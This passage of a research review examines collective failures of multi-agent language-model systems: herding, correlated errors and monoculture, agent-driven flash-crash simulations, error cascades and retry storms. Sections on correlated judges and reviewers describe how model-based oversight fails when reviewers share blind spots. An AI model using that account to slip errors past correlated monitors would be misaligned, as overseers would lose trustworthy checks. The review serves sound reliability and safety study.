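In the trading experiment, the prompt gives the exact reliability of the agent's own signal, but the agent has to infer other traders' evidence from a list of trades. In the song experiment, the agent's own evidence is a title or some lyrics, and the prompt gives everyone else's opinion as a single number. The agents in both experiments may have relied on the clearest number they had. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by giving the traders a vaguer signal and a running tally of purchases.

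The number of agents also differs. A herd has little time to form among eight traders, whereas a song can gain recommendations from 720 agents. But Hansen and Lee still found no herding when they extended some sessions to 20 rounds, so a short sequence probably isn't the main reason for their result.

Agents in a swarm usually see a record of choices without prices, and many of them may act in turn. In these respects the song experiment is closer to most AI systems, especially those in which agents can see earlier votes as they shortlist ideas, rank documents or review each other's work. The trading experiment is closer when each agent has solid evidence of its own, such as the result of a test it has just run. Its most relevant version fixes the price, which makes it nearly the textbook cascade. The models still followed their own signals in that version, so showing agents each other's choices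 is not enough to make them herd.

The market comparison is also an imperfect guide to herding because prices can weaken a herd by making a popular choice more expensive. Some economists have argued that herds disappear when investors can see prices. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) replies that herds can still form if investors choose when to act. But when AI agents see a tally and no price, rising prices can't discourage them from following the majority, so they have more in common with Banerjee's diners than with investors in a well-functioning stock market.

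### Discussions with a right answer

Experimenters can tell whether following the group does harm when a question has a correct answer. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and told them how many other agents had supposedly chosen each answer, and reported herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social experiments on language models, objects that the agents in this test never interacted, because each model only read a fixed text. The set-up also resembles classic psychology experiments so closely that strong models recognise its purpose, which can change their answers. When the auditors had agents talk in a round-table discussion instead, herding fell significantly and disappeared in some configurations.

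The agents in the song experiment affected one another, so the first objection doesn't apply there. The second objection might apply, since a model could recognise the design of Music Lab even if the songs are new. It applies more clearly to the trading study, where the prompt told the models they were taking part in a laboratory experiment.

Discussion may also reduce herding because agents can give their reasons, so a later agent learns more than it would from a count. According to a review by Hashemi and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) found that debate between models made their answers more factual, but Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate can lower accuracy because agents abandon correct answers. Han and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a task involving misinformation. When the agents had more connections to one another, they agreed sooner but were more likely to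 agree confidently on something false.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer did more to turn a model away from correct answers than peers who agreed on the right answer did to correct its mistakes. Even a group that is usually right could therefore lose some of its advantage through discussion.

Making agents stubborn enough to resist wrong peers tends to make them resist correct ones too. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found this trade-off in most of the remedies they tried across 23 models. Letting models reason before answering helped them both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones on questions whose answers they could derive, but the trade-off remained on difficult science questions and questions of factual recall. Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a model was more likely to conform when it was uncertain. An agent that can check its answer by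 running a program therefore has some protection against the herd, much more than one that has to judge which of several research ideas is most promising.

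## Can agents fail together without copying one another?

Hiding agents' choices from one another stops herding, but agents that share training, design or inputs can still make the same mistake. This common-cause correlation undermines the popular argument for using many agents because their separate errors will cancel out.

### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose that N agents estimate the same quantity and the system takes the average. Let s² be the variance of one agent's error, which measures how widely the error spreads around its mean. Let c be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N². Each variance is s² and the covariances average cs², so

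variance = [Ns² + N(N − 1)cs²] / N² = (1 − c)s²/N + cs²

More agents shrink the first term towards zero. The second term, cs², doesn't depend on N, so it sets a floor.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated this floor for language models that make trading decisions. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so c was about 0.48. The formula then gives:

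| Agents | Variance at c = 0.48 | Variance if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 2.1 |

The effective number is how many independent agents would have the same variance. It equals N/(1 + (N − 1)c) and cannot exceed 1/c, which is 2.1 here. An operator who pays for a hundred such agents gets about the same error reduction as two independent agents would provide.

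### What the trading panel measured

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, subtracted the part of each decision that the price gap explained, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in pairs that scored higher on general capability tests. Scores on one such test, together with whether the two models came from the same company, accounted for 58% of the variation among pairs, though sharing a company made no significant difference.

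The remainder after the subtraction isn't necessarily error, though. A trader may have good reasons to respond to a trend or an analyst, and models that responded sensibly to the same cues would also be correlated. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, so single agents would probably be less alike than these figures suggest.

The sample is small, and each model appears in six of the 21 pairs. The result on companies is especially weak because the eight models come from four companies, two from each, so a panel of seven contains only three same-company pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used far more data and did find a difference. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs.

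Mixing models can remove only the correlation that comes from the models. Suppose 30% of the variance comes from habits shared within a model family, 20% from conditions that all agents face, and 50% from each agent alone. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families 0.2. By the formula, a group from one family could act like at most two independent agents, and a group in which every agent comes from a different family could act like at most five. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the main shared condition was that all agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar moments.

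### When every trader reads the same commentary

In each simulated market, traders bought and sold one share for 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The copies received the price and a rough estimate of the true value.

The price stayed closer to the true value when more language models took part, because the models agreed with one another and were roughly right. With no noise traders left, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

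Then Ross and colleagues showed every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up only of language models, the average gap grew to five to seven times the gap with noise traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas every order from every model had done so when the commentary was vague and mixed.

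These results come from five runs per condition without the misleading commentary and three with it. The commentary was also designed to mislead all the agents in the same direction. If an agent treated it as entirely true, it would value a share at 77 to 80 when the estimate was 100, even if it were the only trader in the market. The experiment therefore partly shows that these models treat what they read as true. To isolate the effect of correlation, an experimenter would have to mislead each agent just as often, but at different times or in different directions.

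Each market also contained copies of just one model, so correlation between different models could not affect the results. The claim that better models can create riskier systems thus combines results from two experiments, neither of which tests it directly. The floor is cs², so a more capable model with a higher c could still have a lower floor if its s² were small enough.

The closest financial parallel is common exposure, in which many banks hold the same assets and lose money together without reacting to one another. A shared mistake doesn't itself involve a feedback loop, but it can start one if the first losses force others to sell.

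### Shared errors outside finance

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would give 33%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% and also shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

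*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. A third of the questions were the ones people disagreed on most, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

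Shared error without copying is easiest to see in rough numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models 529 questions of this kind. Copies of a model answered without communicating, and their answers scattered independently around that model's average, as expected. But the average was usually wrong, and collecting more answers only estimated it more precisely. Teams of 30 copies typically had an error 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead, the error would have fallen by at least 74%. All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

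*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no independence among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in live trading, although each model gave its advice separately. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one person's records of 24 stocks. Nearly all the joint advice was also to buy, so the three models were nearly always bound to be right or wrong together.

| Group | Average correlation | Effective number |
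|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, 30 copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, 30 agents from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Zhang, 3 trading advisers | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The main objection to such figures is that some questions are hard, so even two models with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used. Much of the extra correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

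Jo and colleagues' next experiment weakens this objection. They had to infer difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks the same as a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared uncorrelated, and the correlation showed up only after they added other companies' models. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

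A vote can go wrong in either case, because agents that all fail on a hard question can still agree on a wrong answer. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since different training might remove a shared misconception but can't supply a fact that nobody has.

### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared system "algorithmic monoculture." The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when no shock hits the shared system. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

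Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own ranking is perfect 60% of the time and random otherwise, while the algorithm's is perfect 63% of the time and random otherwise. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ranks for itself** | 6.600 | 6.555 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.718 | 6.575 |

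Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they get 6.575 each, less than the 6.600 each would get if neither did. If the firm that hires first misses the best candidate, the second firm may still find her by making its own ranking, but it repeats the mistake if it uses the same one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm with this effect exists whenever two conditions hold. First, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Second, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's top choice must be worth more on average than its second choice. Not every shared algorithm does harm, however. Both firms would gain from the one in the example if it were perfect 70% of the time.

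The loss in the example is also small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related hiring model that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Individual candidates may fare worse. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor matches for the job.

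### Are stronger models more independent or more alike?

Hashemi and colleagues found that stronger models were less swayed by visible popularity, which seems to conflict with Ross and colleagues' finding that stronger models were more correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) supports the second finding with 130 models. When models of similar capability from different developers were compared, the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern.

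Both findings can be true because Hashemi and colleagues measured how far a model's choices moved when it saw what others had chosen, while the other studies measured how similar models' choices were when made without seeing others' choices. A model that always recommended the same four songs would show no herding, yet a thousand copies of it would agree perfectly. Each population in the song experiment used one model, so the herding results don't show how alike different models are.

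The link between capability and similarity has exceptions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested models on common-sense traps, the five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs.

Stronger models also make fewer errors, so they can share fewer mistakes even as their errors become more correlated. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 15.3% of questions. If the error rate falls to 10% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4%. But the second model now shares 64% of the first one's errors instead of 51%, which makes it less useful as a check.

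### Voting, debate and review

Voting works better when agents' wrong answers differ. If four of ten agents find the right answer and the other six each make a different mistake, the right answer still wins. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where a vote can succeed despite substantial correlation among the agents. Voting fails when agents converge on the same wrong answer, as they did on Colombian law.

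Voting can't help if every agent is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, in which all the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though 17 is a small number. Any system that picks one of these models' answers, by voting or by routing, could get at most 94.8% of the problems right.

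Debate can make agents agree more without making them more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after each reflected alone, by 3 to 7 percentage points. A person who trusted unanimous answers would have been misled more often after the debate than before it.

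Mixing two models doesn't reliably fix this. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of small models, and on hard knowledge questions the mixed teams abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. On hard mathematics, however, a mixed team reached 62% after debate, while teams using only one of the two models reached 39% and 21%.

Assigning different roles to copies of one model also has a limited effect on how correlated their errors are. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had a correlation of 0.86. A "skeptic" had errors less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52 overall and about 0.3 to 0.4 on two of the datasets.

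When one model reviews another's work, the dangerous case is a false claim that both accept. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation c, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test the common advice to pick a reviewer from a different model family. They had 15 open models judge the same claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

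A more accurate reviewer from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another company. Under the formula, if both models accept 10% of false claims, lowering c from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping c at 0.36 but choosing a reviewer that accepts only 5% of them reduces it to 2.9%.

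## Can agents set off a flash crash or another chain reaction?

When many agents make the same mistake, the total damage is roughly the sum of the damage each one does. In a chain reaction, each action also gives other agents a reason to act, so a small trigger can do much more damage. The best-known market example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which began with one fund's selling program.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

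Two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price.
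2. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers were disappearing. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, orders to buy shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.
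4. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The index fell another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but nobody could complete a trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

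Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and there were very few buyers when these orders triggered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

The fund's rule was part of one feedback loop. It used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but volume was high partly because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. Because the rule set the fund's sales at 9% of volume, the 27,000 contracts these traders exchanged would call for the fund to sell another 2,430 over the next minute, even though the traders had bought only about 200 more than they sold.

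Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes just as they had on the three previous days. The crash could therefore have happened without them panicking. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

The fund's role is disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program placed only orders that waited for a buyer, which would have pushed the price down less than selling immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half the orders waited for a buyer, and suggested that the usual link between the futures and stock markets had broken down.

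Three conditions matter in all of these accounts: sales arrived faster than new buyers, the buyers already present could buy little, and each sale worsened the prices that other traders were responding to. The five-second pause gave new buyers time to arrive.

### How far one action can spread

Suppose that one unit of action triggers r further units, and each of those triggers r more. The total is

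S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Everything after the first unit is r copies of the same chain, so S = 1 + rS, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − r)

Suppose each sale triggers an average of r further sales in the next round. At r = 0.5, one forced sale leads to two sales in all, counting the first, and at r = 0.9 it leads to ten. The chain also lasts longer at r = 0.9, taking 21 rounds after the first sale to reach 90% of its total, whereas at r = 0.5 it reaches 94% in three. A pause after five such rounds would limit the r = 0.9 chain to 4.7 sales.

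At r = 1, every round is the same size, and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. Real chains stop because something runs out, such as shares to sell, money to buy them with, or an operator's budget. When r is just below 1, small changes in it have a large effect. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20 times the size of the first round.

The formula assumes that r stays constant. In a crash it probably rises, because each sale moves the price further once buyers have left. r could start at 0.5 and pass 1 a few minutes later.

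Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply the formula to investors who use AI. In their model,

r = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into the things the AI predicts, and λ′ is the effect of trades on prices. They estimate r at between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

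If β is zero, r is zero too, no matter how similar the signals are. In that case, correlated traders, like those Ross and colleagues studied, make prices more volatile but don't set off a chain reaction.

The estimate is uncertain. Meng and Chen infer β from how slowly gaps between price and value close, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause. Their data on investors' holdings are quarterly and so can't show a chain reaction that lasts minutes. They also point out that any model with amplifying feedback leads to 1/(1 − r), so we can't tell from the formula which feedback loop is operating.

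### Agents that sell into a falling price

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a crash like the 2010 flash crash with language model agents in the market. They first asked three models to choose between buying, selling and holding in a range of situations. In each situation, the model had 300 shares, either just bought or already held at a 3% loss, and saw how the price had moved over the last five minutes.

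Without any news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when its shares were already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall when its shares were new, but sold in up to a third of cases when they were losing money.

The simulation covered an hour of trading in one asset, worth $100 throughout. Every 240 seconds, each agent bought, sold or held with the frequencies measured for its model. An agent that sold put all its shares into one order. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Each sale moved the price up to five times as much in turbulent minutes as in calm ones, to imitate the way buyers withdrew in 2010.

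Then a large seller with no connection to the agents sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents, the price fell 9.2% and recovered within minutes. DeepSeek agents made the fall much deeper:

| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall | Multiple of 9.2% | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 13.8% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 17.3% | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 800 | 23.7% | 2.6 | 0.61 |
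| 400, deciding every 60 seconds | 35.9% | 3.9 | 0.74 |

The last column gives the r that would produce the same multiple under the formula. These values are only rough, because the price response changes during the crash and an agent can't keep selling shares it no longer has.

With 400 Luna agents, the fall stayed at 9.2%. These agents held as many shares and made decisions as often as the DeepSeek agents, but they didn't respond to the price. Automatically freezing the DeepSeek agents' orders after a sharp drop brought the fall back to 9.2%. The extra fall was therefore caused by the DeepSeek agents' response to falling prices.

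This doesn't show that the selling went through many rounds. The 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, more than half as many as the large seller sold, so a single round of selling could account for much of the difference. Agents that decided every 60 seconds had time for more rounds, but they also sold sooner, while the large seller was still active.

The clearest chain reaction came from stop-loss orders, a simpler rule that needs no language model. When Wang and Saxena gave 400 agents stop-loss orders that sold at a 3% loss, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, and those sales triggered more. Freezing the models' own orders didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, and the price still collapsed in all 150 runs of the 2010-sized crash.

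The main result held when the assumptions changed. In 15 variations of the market and the agents, 400 agents deepened the large crash by at least 3.5 percentage points. Each model had given only nine answers per situation, but resampling those answers still produced falls of between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases.

Market depth mattered more for small shocks. When the large seller sold only 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell 2.6% without agents and 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents. With twice as much demand from the other traders, the drops were 1.3% and 2.2%. The simulated market resembles the market for a thinly traded stock, so a few hundred agents would matter much less for a heavily traded one.

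Some assumptions behind the price crashes weren't tested. The agents followed a table of frequencies, so no model could adjust its trades as the crash unfolded. The other traders always acted on the true value, which made a recovery much more likely than if everyone had been unsure of it. Because these agents trade in an actual market, their crashes are weak evidence about agents that mainly exchange text.

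### Errors that spread and errors that grow

Reid and colleagues describe "cascading reliability failures", in which errors spread through a network of agents and grow. An error can spread without growing. If a research agent gets a date wrong and a writing agent copies it, the finished document has one wrong date. The error grows only if it leads to others, such as a wrong calculation and then a wrong plan.

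Suppose an agent has probability q of adopting an error it receives, and passes its work to k others. Then r, the average number of agents that adopt the error from each affected agent, is kq. In a chain where each agent hands its work to one other, k is 1, so r can't be above 1. With q = 0.4, the third agent after the source adopts the error only 6.4% of the time. If every agent instead passes its work to three others, with the same q, r is 1.2 and the number of affected agents grows from one round to the next.

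*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this by planting an error in a team and counting the agents that adopted it. In chains, the error advanced one step at a time. In more connected teams, an agent could hear the same error from several others, which made adoption more likely. If each message convinces an agent 30% of the time, for example, three independent messages convince it 66% of the time. The paper uses a threshold like r = 1, above which a single error can spread rapidly. The growth stops once every agent has adopted the error.

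Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that a chain reaction also ends when the job does, so a job with a fixed number of steps has a finite chain of effects. If each error causes an average of 1.2 more in the next round (r = 1.2), one error grows to a total of 9.9 after five further rounds, which is bad but limited. Errors can grow without limit only in a loop with no fixed end.

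Yu and colleagues tested whether agents enlarge errors or correct them by running the same question twice, once with an added error, and comparing what each agent received with what it produced. They estimated each agent's response separately, then combined the estimates along the route the work took to predict the error's effect. Across six kinds of team, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored this structure. An error's effect therefore depends on how agents respond and how they are connected, though the effects measured here are changes in content, not the chance that a task fails.

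Studies of real failures have mostly counted types of error. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 types of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of about 200 records, 42% of failures came from how the system was specified, 37% from poor coordination between agents and 21% from inadequate checking. These shares don't measure how often errors spread, because the coordination group includes agents that ignore one another's input, which is the opposite of a spreading error.

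*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the catalogue of failures to agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the original failures, including the repetition of finished steps, don't arise there because they depend on a shared process. Having separate owners introduces new failures, but it can also remove at least one way for agents to get stuck in an endless loop.

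### What "17.2 times" measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering tasks such as financial analysis, web research and programming. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times.

The factor of 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many failures. The single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so even a team that always failed would fail less than twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives another limit. If a job fails whenever any of n independent agents makes an error, it can fail at most n times as often as a single agent. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and the largest teams in the study had nine.

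The factor instead estimates the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination. The average success rates look much less dramatic:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
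| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent agents exchanged no messages, so their errors couldn't cascade from one to another. The study recorded no coordination failures among them, which makes their high error factor hard to interpret. A program joined their answers without comparing them, so any mistakes stayed in. The factor also had no statistically significant relation to success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.658).

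Some teams did fail badly. On a planning task in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57% of the time, teams of independent agents 17% and teams with a coordinator 28%. But Kim and colleagues trace much of this to wasted effort. In one example, a team split a three-step job between three agents, two of which did unnecessary work. Single agents and teams had the same total budget, so coordination left less for reasoning.

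There is a little evidence that errors can grow. Accumulated numerical errors appeared in 21% to 24% of cases with single agents and in 26% with the most complex arrangement, where agents passed rounding errors to one another. The rate fell to 18% with only a coordinator or only debate, so checking by other agents reduced this kind of error in two of the three arrangements that used it.

### The same collapse without a market

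Ordinary computer networks can also collapse through a chain reaction, which engineers call a retry storm. When a service is overloaded, some requests fail. The programs that sent them try again, which adds to the load, so more requests fail. If each attempt fails with probability f and the sender always tries again, a request takes an average of 1/(1 − f) attempts. This is the same amplification formula as for forced sales, applied to failed requests.

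Suppose that a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. After a brief interruption, 150 arrive in one second. What happens next depends on how well the service copes with overload:

| Second | Attempts if it still answers 100 | Attempts if it answers only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 130 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 210 |
| 4 | 90 | 240 |

In the first case, each second's failed requests join 80 new ones, but the backlog shrinks and the service recovers. In the second, the service spends half its time on requests whose senders have already given up, so the load keeps rising even though the service could normally handle 80 new requests a second easily.

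This is a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the original trigger has gone because its own response sustains the problem. The lasting imbalance in Kiselev's router model works similarly. Restarting the service, or turning senders away until the backlog clears, can restore normal operation without added capacity.

A retry storm has the same three conditions as the 2010 crash: requests arrive quickly, capacity is short, and each sender's response makes conditions worse for the others. But it has no prices, and the senders need not be competing or even know that others exist. If a group of agents stalls because they all retry failed calls to a tool, ordinary engineering explains the stall, and the market comparison adds little.

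Known incidents with agents look more like this than like a flash crash, and many don't involve a growing chain. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 failures in deployed agents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. An agent that keeps repeating a failed step has r = 1, because each attempt leads to exactly one more. Its costs rise steadily until the budget runs out, whereas a flash crash is fast and gets worse as it goes. The catalogue's categories don't show whether any of the 63 failures spread from agent to agent.

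The reactive loops that Anthropic describes could become such a crash if each message drew more than one reply. If every message drew two, a single message would lead to 1,024 in the tenth round of replies. In Anthropic's two-agent example, each message draws only one. Stalled locks slowed Cursor's agents, but there was no sign of a chain of failures. The flood of requests in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment is closer to a chain reaction, but it would be one only if rejected requests had made the agents send more.

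To identify risks, Darius and colleagues constructed a hypothetical scenario in which trading agents destabilise an electricity market. Meng and Chen cite real price jumps, such as the 67% rise in Lyft's shares after a typing error. These jumps show that automated markets can overreact, but not that language model agents were responsible. None of these cases is a documented flash crash inside an AI system.

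An experimenter could test whether agents add anything to a retry storm by replacing them with simple scripts that retry on the same schedule. If the system still collapsed in the same way, the agents' reasoning would be irrelevant. If it collapsed only with the agents, perhaps because they responded to failure by starting helpers or rushing to claim the remaining capacity, the comparison with panicking traders would be much more useful.

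## Do agents hoard or overrun shared resources?

Agents can exhaust a shared resource when too many of them ask for it at once, even without hoarding or a chain reaction. Most experiments measure this kind of overload. The evidence on hoarding comes almost entirely from developers' accounts of their own agent teams.

### A bar that is pleasant only when it is quiet

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a puzzle about El Farol, a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. Everyone decides at the same time whether to go, knowing only how full the bar was on earlier nights. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

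Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the puzzle into the Minority Game in 1997. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and the players on the less popular side win. A rule that works for a few players fails once most players use it. Simple adaptive programs can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies differ enough, according to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026).

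In Huberman and Hogg's model, agents crowded together because their information was delayed. Players in these games have up-to-date information, but it only covers the past, and each player needs to know what the others are about to do.

### Seven agents and two slots

Suppose that seven agents share a resource with two slots per round, and that each agent tries to get a slot with a probability of 2/7. On average, two agents try. If they decide independently, the probability that exactly *a* of them try is

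P(a) = [7! / (a!(7 − a)!)] × (2/7)^a × (5/7)^(7 − a)

This gives no agents trying in 9.5% of rounds, one in 26.6% and two in 31.9%. In the remaining 32%, at least three agents try and overload the resource.

Now suppose the agents are perfectly correlated, so one draw decides for all of them. Then all seven try with probability 2/7 (29%), and otherwise none do.

| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
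|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overload | 32% | 29% |
| Average number trying in an overloaded round | 3.4 | 7 |
| Agents above capacity, averaged over all rounds | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| Slots filled per round, if two agents still get in during an overload | 1.54 | 0.57 |

The correlated agents cause overloads slightly less often, but those overloads are much worse, and the agents leave both slots empty 71% of the time. Overload frequency and severity therefore need separate measures.

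Correlation between agents makes total demand vary more, just as correlation between errors makes their average vary more. In the example, the variance of demand is 1.4 for independent agents and 10 for perfectly correlated ones. Mori and Johnson argue that this extra variance makes overload more likely. With four agents and two slots, perfect correlation does raise the overload rate, from 31% to 50%, but with seven agents and two slots it lowers the rate a little.

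Independent choice isn't ideal either, since it overloads the resource in almost a third of rounds. A rota that admits two agents at a time would never overload it or waste a slot, but somebody has to draw up the rota and the agents have to follow it.

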